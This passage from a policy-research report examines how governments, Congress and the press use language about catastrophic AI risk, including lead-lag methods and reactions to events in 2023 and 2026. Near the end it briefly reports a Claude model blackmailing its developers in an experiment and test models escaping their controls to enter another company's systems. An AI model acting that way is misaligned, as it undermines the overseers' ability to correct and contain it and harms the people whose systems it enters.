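Britain said it refused to sign because the statement said too little about danger. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* similarly suggests that the refusal could show willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. That is a generous interpretation. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, quote the British side as saying it would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest", which is compatible with almost any motive, including a wish to stay close to Washington. A variable that recorded only "did not sign" would not distinguish Vance's position from Britain's as RUSI interprets it.

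France's absence from the September call is another reason for caution because, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out at the time, not signing is different from opposing the principle. Seven weeks later Macron hosted the Paris Call, which cites the September text approvingly. Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had signed both. Germany and Spain had signed only the September call, but it is unclear whether they declined to sign the Paris Call or were not asked. A useful dataset would therefore distinguish governments that signed from those that attended without signing, those that publicly refused, and those that had no known chance to sign.

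### American executive texts

A president needs no other government's consent, so American texts can change far more abruptly than summit declarations. The most important part of an executive order is often a definition or a verb, because those determine who must do what.

The most relevant passage in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a threat: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example had more practical effect than most speeches about extinction, because the order required developers of such models to report their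 safety tests to the government.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His replacement order, issued on 23 January 2025, made it US policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" and required officials to write an action plan within 180 days. Judging by these two orders alone, the government had moved from concern about control to seeking dominance.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, only partly fits that account. Most of it concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports, but it also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", recommends research into controlling AI, and asks officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Some of the vocabulary of 2023 therefore outlasted the reporting duty on companies. The plan mostly recommends work for government agencies,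 some of it in partnership with developers.

A comparison should record the verb and its subject as well as the danger mentioned. "Companies must report" and "agencies should study" can refer to the same danger, and a frequency count would count them the same way.

Names of institutions can be compared in the same way. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. That June the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Paris Call refers to an international network for AI "Measurement, Evaluation and Science", formerly a network of AI safety institutes.

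These changes show that "safety" had become a less attractive word to several governments, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk in particular. The word had covered bias and misinformation as well as rogue AI. The British announcement moved away from bias and misinformation but kept weapons and cyberattacks, so the focus on extreme harms had arguably sharpened.

### Three leaders' messages in one month

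In November 2026, prominent statements on the dangers of advanced AI came from Britain, the United Nations and China within a few weeks, but they contained different kinds of claim.

The UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* on 30 November. He wants countries to adopt that principle and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement. The principle is a demand, and it only implies that humans could lose control. A coder who counted every such demand as catastrophic-risk language would have to count decades of routine references to "human oversight" too. Burnham also warned that AI might soon reach the point of improving itself without human direction. This warning is much better evidence of what he fears because it is a claim about what could happen.

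The principle also closely matches one in the September call, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Britain was not among the call's first signatories, but ten weeks later its prime minister was promoting the same idea under the name "Manchester Compact". The missing signature would therefore have been an unreliable indicator of his views.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This is a demand for action with a deadline, but "risks" could mean anything from fraud to extinction. Because Guterres heads no government, he can put a subject on other people's agendas but cannot carry out the policy himself, so a study of whether leaders act on their warnings should leave him out.

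The Chinese text makes the boldest claims of the three. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post on Trump and superintelligence.

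Sheehan's judgement depends on the outlet as much as the words. Chinese scholars can write more freely in academic journals, where a warning is weak evidence of the leadership's views. *Qiushi* publishes speeches by Xi Jinping as well as essays by officials and academics. The Party's approval of the journal makes any essay in it significant, but an academic's article is not a policy statement, and giving it the same weight as a speech by Xi would overstate its authority. A dataset should therefore record both the author's rank and the outlet for each Chinese text. It should also count an article and its reprints as one text, because Chinese media often republish important articles.

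### What translation does to a count

Some distinctions in risk language are hard to count in Chinese. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese reporter would have difficulty showing what changed when the British institute was renamed. *Shikong*, the usual term for going out of control, is also the ordinary word for a car that skids or a situation that gets out of hand. A translator working into English has to choose between the technical-sounding "loss of control" and the more casual "getting out of hand", so two competent translations of one essay could give different counts.

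European languages cause similar problems. The English title of the Paris Call refers to "safety and security", while the French title has only *sécurité*. The September call's English title refers to "Frontier AI Models", its Finnish title to the most advanced models, and its Swedish title to advanced models. All three versions came from the same office on the same day, but a search for literal equivalents of "frontier" would find only the English one. French *contrôle* can also mean inspection, so it is unclear whether a speaker who uses it wants people to check AI or to command it.

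Coders should work in the original language and label each passage by its meaning, and a second translator should check the difficult passages. Where a government publishes an official English version, coders should enter it separately, because officials may choose stronger or softer words for foreign readers.

### Comments on an American plan

Governments also receive texts from people who hope to influence official wording. Before writing the Action Plan, the White House asked the public for suggestions, and it published 10,068 of them in April 2025. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of these closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model to classify the whole collection. The model gave each comment up to two of six labels. The label relevant to catastrophic risk is "Safety Advocate", which the instructions define as someone who prioritises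 "minimizing long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

The researchers found that, in comments on the plan, industry mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society asked for accountability, protection of rights and limits on harm. Industry rarely advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception.

How small is uncertain, because Carvão and colleagues apply the label more loosely than they define it. In their discussion, they also place Intel among the safety advocates, largely because it recommended secure chips and tools for tracing where data come from. Those proposals have little to do with humanity losing control of AI. The instructions also list "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks, which makes the two labels harder to tell apart.

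Reading in context avoided a common kind of false match. Harvard's Allen Lab warned that AI's power to manufacture consensus and manipulate voters could pose "an existential challenge to free societies". The researchers treat the lab as an example of their "Public Interest AI" group, which fits better because the comment is about democracy.

The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99 per cent of the time for the kind of organisation that wrote a comment, but only about 85 per cent of the time for the comment's worldview. Both models can make the same mistake, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with human coders. The 15 per cent of comments with mismatched worldview labels could also be several times the share that mention catastrophe.

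Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 9,583. That was reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but it could bias a study of fear, because a comment that said only that AI will kill everyone proposed no policy and might well have been discarded. The civil society group includes individuals, universities and trade associations, along with PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so its 9,318 comments don't measure what campaigners wanted.

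The study came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it could not test whether the comments influenced the plan. A follow-up could search the plan for distinctive phrases from the comments. But even a close match with industry's wishes would prove little, because Trump's January order had already announced the goal of American dominance. Companies knew what the White House wanted to hear, and many may have written accordingly. A better sign of influence would be an unusual proposal that appeared in a few comments and later in the plan, but not in the administration's earlier statements.

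### African governments and the limits of software

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI made by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, a collection too small for software analysis. It also uses national AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union's own strategy.

They considered topic models and trained classifiers but rejected both. African governments still issue few statements that are mainly about AI, and those in the collection differ too much in length, language and type for such methods to give stable results. Instead they read every document in full and rated its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. This was the right choice for 35 texts, but they report no comparison between independent coders, so another reader might have given different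 ratings.

All 14 strategies received a "high" rating for their emphasis on development. Attention to safety ranged from low in six, including Egypt's and Senegal's, to high in Nigeria's and Morocco's. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural risks, which include concentrated power, weakened democracy and AI that pursues goals harmful to people. Only the last is close to catastrophic-risk language, and they did not count it separately, so their finding suggests that such language is rare in African official texts but does not show how rare.

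The ratings also vary with the kind of document. Nine countries appear in both collections. In Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia, the strategy was rated higher than the speeches for attention to safety, and South Africa was the only country where the speeches were rated higher. Ethiopia had the widest gap, with a medium-high rating for its strategy and a low one for its speeches. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." A strategy often has a required section on risks, whereas a leader giving a speech can skip the subject. Comparing one country's strategy with another's speeches would therefore produce differences that come from the kind of document and not from the countries.

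The paper suggests that scarce resources partly explain the neglect, since governments short of money for health and electricity have reasons to put distant dangers second. It considers this explanation incomplete because disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa, and large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

Signatures on international texts give a different impression of the same governments. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are all listed in the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions catastrophic harm. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for control of frontier models. The signatures show that they accepted such wording when others proposed it, but their own speeches and strategies are a better guide to how often they raise the subject themselves.

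## Do lawmakers follow the public and the press?

A count of warnings does not show what prompted them. Officials may be repeating what they read in the newspapers or hear from voters, or they may have raised the danger before either took much interest. Researchers usually try to distinguish these possibilities by checking whose attention to an issue changed first. Nobody appears to have done this for catastrophic-risk language, but political scientists have done it for discussion of AI in general and for dozens of other issues.

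### How a lead-lag test works

Suppose a researcher has the number of times officials mentioned AI catastrophe in each week. The best guide to this week's number is usually the last few weeks, because debates run on and the same members keep returning to the subject. A lead-lag test checks whether past press coverage improves on that guess. With two weeks of history, the equation is:

officials this week = a + b₁ × officials last week + b₂ × officials two weeks ago + c₁ × press last week + c₂ × press two weeks ago + error

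The *b* terms measure how much officials' mentions carry over from week to week, and the *c* terms measure how much press coverage adds. If c₁ is 0.1, ten extra articles last week are associated with one extra official mention this week, other things being equal.

A Granger test compares this equation with one that leaves out the press. If including the press improves the prediction by more than chance would explain, economists say that the press "Granger-causes" official mentions. The researcher then swaps the two series to see whether official mentions also help to predict coverage. Sometimes each series helps to predict the other. *Triggered* (2026), a study of news and online communities, found signs of a feedback loop on Reddit's news forum, where coverage set off discussion and the discussion preceded more coverage.

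The term "Granger-causes" can mislead, because the test is only about prediction. Suppose newspapers preview a Senate hearing on AI a week before it takes place. The coverage will help predict the senators' warnings, even though the hearing was already scheduled and prompted the articles. Similarly, reporters publish within hours of an alarming incident, while legislators may have to wait until parliament next sits. The press will seem to lead even if legislators were reacting to the incident and never read the coverage.

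Trends also cause false results, since any two series that rise together will seem to predict each other, and talk about AI rose almost everywhere after ChatGPT. The test therefore requires *stationary* series, whose average and variability stay steady over time. *Shifting Narratives* (2025) had to check for this before using Granger tests on news and public opinion about homelessness. The usual remedy is to analyse week-to-week changes instead of levels.

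Running many tests also produces chance findings, because about one in twenty unrelated pairs will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Triggered* corrected for this and also checked the errors in its equations for remaining patterns. A seemingly significant link between negative posts on the forum and coverage of the politician Pete Buttigieg failed the second check.

*Vector autoregression* extends the method to several series at once. Officials, the press and the public each have an equation, in which the current value depends on past values of all three series. The individual coefficients are hard to interpret because a rise in coverage may affect officials, whose speeches then affect coverage. Researchers therefore calculate an *impulse response*, which uses the equations to trace how a sudden jump in one series affects the others week by week.

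Suppose c₁ is 0.1, b₁ is 0.3 and the other effects are zero. A one-off jump of ten articles adds one official mention the next week, 0.3 the week after and 0.09 the week after that. In total, the jump adds about 1.4 mentions.

### The closest existing test

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) applied these methods to US discussion of AI from January 2017 to December 2019. The study used 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing "artificial intelligence". Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in that period, so only about one in 750 concerned AI, and fewer than half of the members with accounts ever mentioned it.

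Schiff used dictionaries to label texts with three frames: innovation (growth and business), competition (rivalry with China and military power) and ethics (issues from bias and privacy to safety). One text could have several frames. The main model estimated how much one group's weekly output changed when another's rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical swing. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

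| Group that rises | Group that responds | All AI talk | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | 22.4%* | 13.1% | 20.2%* | 3.7% |
| New York Times | Congress | 13.1%* | 13.6% | 18.0%* | 3.7% |
| Congress | New York Times | 8.5%* | 6.1% | 9.0%* | 1.2% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4%* | 2.8% | 1.7%* | 1.4% |

Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics. The press seemed to have a smaller influence on Congress, and Congress seemed to have some influence on the press.

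These percentages compare the groups within the same week, so they do not show which group changed first. When Schiff used only coverage and tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. That could mean that members of Congress respond within days, but it could equally mean that a product launch or a scandal set everyone talking at once.

The public's apparent effect on Congress (22.4 per cent) is larger than Congress's apparent effect on the public (2.4 per cent), probably mostly because the groups differ in size. A count that averages seven tweets a week will vary by nearly 40 per cent through chance alone, while one that averages 31,000 will hardly vary. The same link between the two will therefore look large as a percentage of Congress's tweets and small as a percentage of the public's. Schiff uses the gap as the main argument that the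 public influences Congress, but a same-week association looks much the same whichever group is treated as the cause, and the two results have almost identical significance levels (0.003 and 0.002).

The 22.4 per cent figure is uncertain. It represents 1.49 extra tweets on a weekly average that Schiff gives as 6.66, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.4 a week, which would make the rise about 16 per cent. A check on individual members is also hard to reconcile with the other results. It gives 1.10 extra tweets a week for the whole of Congress but 5.45 for the 42 members most interested in AI. Both figures can be true only if the other members tweeted less about AI whenever the public tweeted more.

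Schiff's vector autoregression, which used two weeks of history, provides better evidence of a lead. Past public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's AI tweets and the Times for 4 to 5 per cent, though the effect of the Times was borderline. But the type of impulse response that Schiff used assigns same-week movements to one group or another in an order set by the researcher, so some of the public's lead may reflect the same-week link.

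The study's frames matter more than its statistics for catastrophic-risk language. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT, and no frame covers catastrophe. The ethics dictionary contains "humanity", "threat" and "human control", so the study would have counted a tweet about extinction in the same category as tweets about biased algorithms. Schiff knew that the US Department of Homeland Security had used a "Threat to Humanity" frame in 2017, but chose three broader frames.

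The estimated effect of the Times on ethics tweets was 13.6 per cent, slightly above its effect on AI tweets overall. With only 413 ethics tweets in three years, Schiff could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that members ignored coverage of ethics.

People who put #AI in their tweets are also an unrepresentative sample of the public. Only 5 per cent of their tweets used the ethics frame, while 19 per cent used the innovation frame, and many of the writers may have worked in technology or sold it. Schiff's earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), found that the public did not seem to shape concrete policy proposals and that the American AI agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". If that is still true, a study of catastrophic-risk language should track what experts and campaigners say at least as closely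 as what the public tweets.

### Which part of the public Congress follows

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, had far more data because they studied politics as a whole. They took about 650,000 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014 and used a topic model to find 46 political issues, such as gun violence, Ebola and student debt. They then measured how much attention Congress, 36 media outlets and several groups of Twitter users gave each issue every day. The groups included a random sample of American users, people who followed major news outlets and, for each party, people who followed several of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

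The vector autoregression predicted each day's attention to an issue from the previous seven days. When a party's supporters raised their attention to an issue by ten percentage points for one day, the party's members of Congress raised theirs by about three points in total over the following 15 days, or roughly 0.2 points a day. The same jump among the general public produced a rise of 2 points for Democrats in Congress and 1.5 for Republicans. Influence in the other direction was weaker. For example, the same jump among members of Congress raised Republican supporters' attention by only about one point. The media also led Congress more than the reverse.

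Schiff did find that the public mattered, but the public in that study had already shown an interest in AI, so it resembles the attentive groups in the older study more than the random sample. Together, the two studies suggest that if members follow anyone on AI risk, they are more likely to follow their party's activists, or people who already care about AI, than the average voter.

Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive because they could not rule out outside causes. Many of their issues began with an event, such as the crash of a Malaysia Airlines plane in Ukraine. Twitter users heard about the crash within hours, so an apparent lead of a day may only show which group reacts faster. They also point out that politicians' attention to political issues varies more than the public's. A ten-point jump in attention is therefore more likely to start in Congress, though one that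 starts among supporters has a bigger effect.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports on 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. It found that state legislators followed the lead of their own constituents, especially engaged partisans, and of Congress. Local media had a moderate influence, while national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence. A researcher asking why a state senator began talking about extinction would therefore learn little from the New York Times and more from what members of Congress had been saying.

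### When the news moves parliaments

European researchers have mostly studied parliamentary questions rather than tweets. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, combined 97,634 questions from seven countries with newspaper front pages and, for Denmark, radio news. They sorted the questions and news into about 20 topics and compared each month with the one before.

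When a topic's share of the news rose by one percentage point, its share of parliamentary questions rose by 0.126 points the next month. A one-point rise in its share of questions raised its share of the news by only 0.029 points. Earlier questions had a larger effect on later ones, as a topic that gained a point in its share of questions one month kept 0.273 points of that gain the next.

Opposition parties responded to the news twice as strongly as governing parties (0.134 points against 0.067). News is mostly about things going wrong, which opposition parties can use to attack the government. The gap was wider in countries where one party governed alone. But when the researchers analyzed each country separately, the gap was clear only in Belgium and Spain, so we can't safely assume it holds in Britain or anywhere else.

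Opposition parties were more inclined to describe AI as a threat in Chueri and Törnberg's data. If they also take more of their cues from the press, a wave of frightening coverage would show up mainly in speeches by opposition members, who cannot pass laws. A test that combined ministers and opposition members in one series would then show officials following the news, even if the ministers ignored it.

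*When the media matter for politics* (Vliegenthart and Walgrave, 2011) compared 10,556 questions and other challenges to Belgian ministers from 1993 to 2000 with 180,265 news items, week by week. Each extra item on an issue went with about 0.0012 more questions per party the following week. At that rate, a hundred extra items would go with about 1.2 more questions across the ten parties in the analysis.

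Coverage had more effect on small parties and opposition parties. It also had more effect when a party had stressed the issue in its manifesto or when the cabinet had just discussed it. This suggests that coverage of AI would prompt the most questions just after a government had hosted a summit or announced a new institute. It is also hardest in those weeks to tell whether members are responding to the press or to the government.

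Some studies find that the media matter less. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) describes nineteen earlier studies, of which eight found a considerable influence on politicians' agendas and four found some. Vliegenthart and Walgrave note that earlier research found more influence on symbolic activities, such as questions and speeches, than on substantial ones, such as decisions. Vliegenthart and colleagues suggest that for bills, the press might even follow parliament. The press could therefore account for most of the rise and fall in officials' warnings but have little effect on which AI laws pass.

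### Measuring press attention

Most of these studies measure media salience by counting stories, but they select the stories differently. Schiff counted every Times article that contained "artificial intelligence". The seven-country study used only front pages, which are a better guide to what editors thought important. For Britain, it used only the Wednesday edition of The Times, so it would miss a story that broke on a Thursday and was over by Tuesday. The Belgian study combined the front pages of five newspapers with the evening news from four television stations.

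A count of articles about AI is a poor measure of alarm about AI. In Schiff's data, about nine in ten Times articles on AI contained an innovation word such as "growth" or "business" because articles are long, so that measure can hardly rise when coverage changes. Counting passages about extinction or loss of control would be better, as for officials' speeches. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mentions two studies that did something similar for news. One found growing concern about losing control of AI over 30 years of Times coverage, and the other treated existential risk as one of four main narratives in AI news.

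A test based only on the Times could miss a strong response to Fox News among Republican members of Congress if they seldom read the Times. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and between outlets with different politics. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* cites research finding that the match between the Times and congressional tweets also varies by policy area. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that most studies of AI coverage concern the Global North, which leaves less research to build on outside rich countries.

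Combining several outlets helps if their coverage rises and falls together. In Belgium, the weekly correlations between French and Dutch newspapers and television stations ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. But those figures cover all issues, and outlets that give similar space to a strike or an election may disagree about whether extinction is a serious subject.

Newspapers also report what officials say. When a prime minister warns of extinction, the next day's articles about the speech count as press coverage. Coverage then follows officials, but only because newspapers reported the speech. If the articles continue into the next week and other politicians comment, the press will also seem to lead officials. Recording who gives the warning in each article would let researchers separate coverage of politicians from coverage of scientists or companies.

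Even the choice of which day ends the week can create a false lead in weekly counts. If the week ends on Sunday, a speech on Sunday evening and the report of it in Monday's paper fall in different weeks, so the official seems to be a week ahead of the press. Daily counts avoid this, but for a rare kind of statement most of them will be zero.

### An experiment with state legislators

A randomised experiment can show causation in a way that timing cannot. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. All six invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Some told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control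 version gave only basic information about the think tank.

Narratives raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email. The researchers claim only that narratives did at least as well as expert information. Messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as messages about economics and geopolitics for both parties.

The emails were assigned at random and legislators in every group lived through the same weeks, so an incident or a news story could not explain the difference between groups. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that outside messages can affect legislators' attention than any of the lead-lag studies.

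But "engagement" meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending the webinar. A click takes a second, and an aide may have made it. The increase is also relative. If 5 per cent of legislators had responded to the control email, a 30 per cent rise would bring the figure to 6.5 per cent. This measure does not show whether legislators changed their minds, spoke about AI in public or sponsored a bill.

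Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions. They also engaged more in states that had not yet passed any law on AI, perhaps because they had more to learn, so interest in AI should not be treated as a sign of policy.

None of the stories was about human extinction, so the experiment does not show whether such a message would attract legislators or put them off. A new version could test this by sending some offices an extinction warning from well-known scientists and others a story about present-day harm. Researchers could then follow the legislators for two years and compare their speeches and bills. Most legislators in both groups would probably do nothing about AI, but with 7,300 of them, even a small difference might be detectable.

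### The test that is still missing

A proper lead-lag test of catastrophic-risk language would cover January 2022 to late 2026, about 255 weeks. It would track mentions of extinction, loss of control and AI in general as separate series, so that a surge of speeches about jobs or chips isn't mistaken for a surge of alarm. It would also separate ministers, other governing-party members and the opposition, and exclude witnesses' words. The press data would come from several outlets with different politics and exclude articles that only report officials' warnings.

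Since official warnings are rare, a model for counts would suit them better than ordinary regression, which can predict fewer than zero. In words, the equation is:

log(expected warnings this week) = constant + past warnings + past press warnings + incidents + general AI talk + days parliament sat

The term for incidents matters most in the model. Someone who has not seen the officials' series should list the dates of major model releases, accidents, expert statements and summits, and score how serious each was. If press coverage still predicts official warnings after the model accounts for these events, the claim that officials follow the news becomes more credible. If the effect disappears, both were probably reacting to the same events. The model should also include the days parliament sat, because members cannot give floor speeches during a recess.

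The harder problem is finding enough warnings. In the simplest count model, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

warnings needed ≈ (2.8 / ln(1 + effect))²

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and the effect is the proportional rise in warnings when press coverage goes up by one standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 13 per cent, about what Schiff found for the Times, would require about 525 warnings. But warnings come in clusters. If their weekly variance is three times their average, the number needed triples to about 1,600. If incidents also explain half of the variation in press coverage, controlling for them doubles that number to more than 3,000.

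Floor speeches alone will not supply that many. Even if 5 per cent of the candidate speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected contained a warning of catastrophe, all 33 parliaments would provide only about 970 in 40 months. A researcher would have to add hearings, written questions and social media posts, or settle for detecting only large effects. Pooling countries also assumes that politicians in Japan and Kenya respond to the press in the same way, which the European results give reason to doubt.

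More weeks would not fully solve the problem either, because much of the language probably came in two bursts, in 2023 and 2026, which are closer to two observations than to 255. The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis leaving out each burst in turn, and check whether an equation fitted to the years before 2026 predicts that year's warnings.

Unrelated news can help separate the effect of press coverage from the effect of the incidents themselves. Newspapers have less room for an AI incident during an election or a war than in a quiet week. If officials give fewer warnings after incidents in the crowded weeks than after equally serious ones in quiet weeks, that would be good evidence that coverage itself affects how often they warn. The comparison would have to account for politicians also being busy with the election or war. Natural disasters abroad might work better, since they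 can fill the front pages without taking up much of parliament's time.

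## What officials said after the shocks of 2023 and 2026

A single dated event can be informative with far fewer warnings than the hundreds a lead-lag test needs. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Members of Congress did not choose the date, so comparing what they said before and after it is a rough natural experiment.

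### Before and after an event

The researcher first fixes a window on each side of the event, so that nobody can later pick the dates that give the best result. Counting speakers as well as statements helps, because one senator can post twenty times. Finally, the researcher checks whether the change lasts.

In an invented example, six members warn of catastrophe in the two weeks before an event. In the two weeks after it, 40 do, including five of the original six, so 35 are new. Three months later the researcher checks another two weeks and finds nine speakers, made up of the five regulars and four of the newcomers:

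persistence = new speakers who warn again / all new speakers = 4 / 35 ≈ 11 per cent

The total is still 50% higher than before the event, even though almost 90% of the people who joined in have stopped.

The right window length depends on the kind of text. Members of Congress post on X within hours, but leaders plan major speeches long in advance. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement 106 days after its release and Rishi Sunak 149 days after, so a two-week window would miss both.

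The "before" window should also be a calm period, which rules out the two weeks before Coxon's post. Two members of Congress called for a ban on superintelligence during those weeks, and alarming news about AI had been coming out since July. Early summer would be a better baseline. The House was in recess when Coxon posted, so a count of floor speeches that week would show no reaction, however worried members were.

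### The burst of 2023

The first burst began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. It grew with the extinction statement of 30 May, which Verma (2023) covered for the Washington Post the same day in *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee happened to hold hearings before and after the statement, on 16 May and 25 July. Extinction and loss of control took up much more of the second hearing than of the first. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and imagined an AI that decided on its own to create a pandemic virus.

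This looks like an effect of the statement, but the witnesses had changed too. The July panel consisted of Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had spent most of the previous decade working on how to control AI. Blumenthal told them their written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares. The senators might have talked about extinction with these witnesses even without the statement, although the statement may be one reason the subcommittee invited them.

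Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, heard the warnings but did not repeat them. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and described a dystopia in which two or three corporations controlled AI.

The tone had cooled by the time of the Senate's forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December. Chuck Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many of the experts who had spoken out, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Attendees described a clear divide over how seriously to take the existential threat. Todd Young, a Republican who helped organise the forum, said there were "many gradations in between" doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

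It is less clear how quickly the burst faded. In June 2025, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compared new concern in Congress with that of spring 2023 and predicted that the new concern would be "more durable". This implies that the earlier concern had not lasted, but it is one writer's impression. Stanford HAI's count of legislative mentions of AI rose by a fifth in 2024, so talk about AI in general did not fade. Measuring the decline would require weekly counts of news articles and web searches about extinction in particular.

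### The quieter period

Committee members discussed catastrophic risk at a hearing on AI and China in June 2025, between the shocks of 2023 and 2026, which is evidence that officials don't only echo the news. Transformer singled out seven of the 16 members recorded as present for their grasp of advanced AI and its risks. Four were Democrats and three were Republicans. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and asked whether China, Russia or the United States could lose control of its own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

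Tokuda and Johnson were both responding to Mark Beall, the witness who had warned about loss of control, so they might not have raised the subject without him. Raja Krishnamoorthi's remarks are better evidence because he had evidently planned to discuss it. In the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, he warns of rogue AI before any witness has spoken, and he had brought a film clip and a plan for an AGI Safety Act.

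There was some news in this period too. Neal Dunn, a Republican, brought up a recent experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers. But nothing that spring caused public alarm like that of 2023 or September 2026, so members raised the subject after much less news than would be expected if they were simply repeating public concerns.

In December 2025, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said that the "science-fiction fear of AI running the world" was no longer so outrageous, The Independent reported. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that superintelligent AI could become independent of human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". Most of the speech was about other things, above all jobs and the wealth of AI investors (Congressional Record, 2026). As a remedy he proposed a ban on new data centres, which he also defended on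 grounds of electricity prices and the environment. A count of speeches that warn of extinction would include this one, but would not measure how small a part of his case the warning was.

Sanders said in the speech that he had met AI researchers in California and that Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control. Around that time he appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Ladish as part of a drive by AI safety advocates to persuade the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. So Sanders spoke about catastrophe without needing a wave of news, though experts and campaigners helped him.

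The House roundtable of 16 April 2026 gives weaker support. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank that had sent Hodan Omaar to the 2023 forum, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." The article posted by the Office of Rep. Min quotes or describes the concerns of eight members, but only Crane clearly raised human destruction, and he did so in a question. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, imagined a house on fire in ten years if Congress failed to act, but did not specify what harm he meant.

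The roundtable also came after Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Several members said the announcement worried them, so the roundtable is a poor test of what Congress says when AI is not in the news.

### From July to September 2026

In late July 2026, according to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controls and entered another company's systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asking for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. All 19 signatories were Democrats.

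The letter's signers called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and wanted Congress to act before one led to "a much larger catastrophe". But their examples of what was at stake were hospitals and banks, and they gave a full paragraph to unemployment. The letter therefore probably doesn't count as catastrophic-risk language, even though it uses the word "catastrophe".

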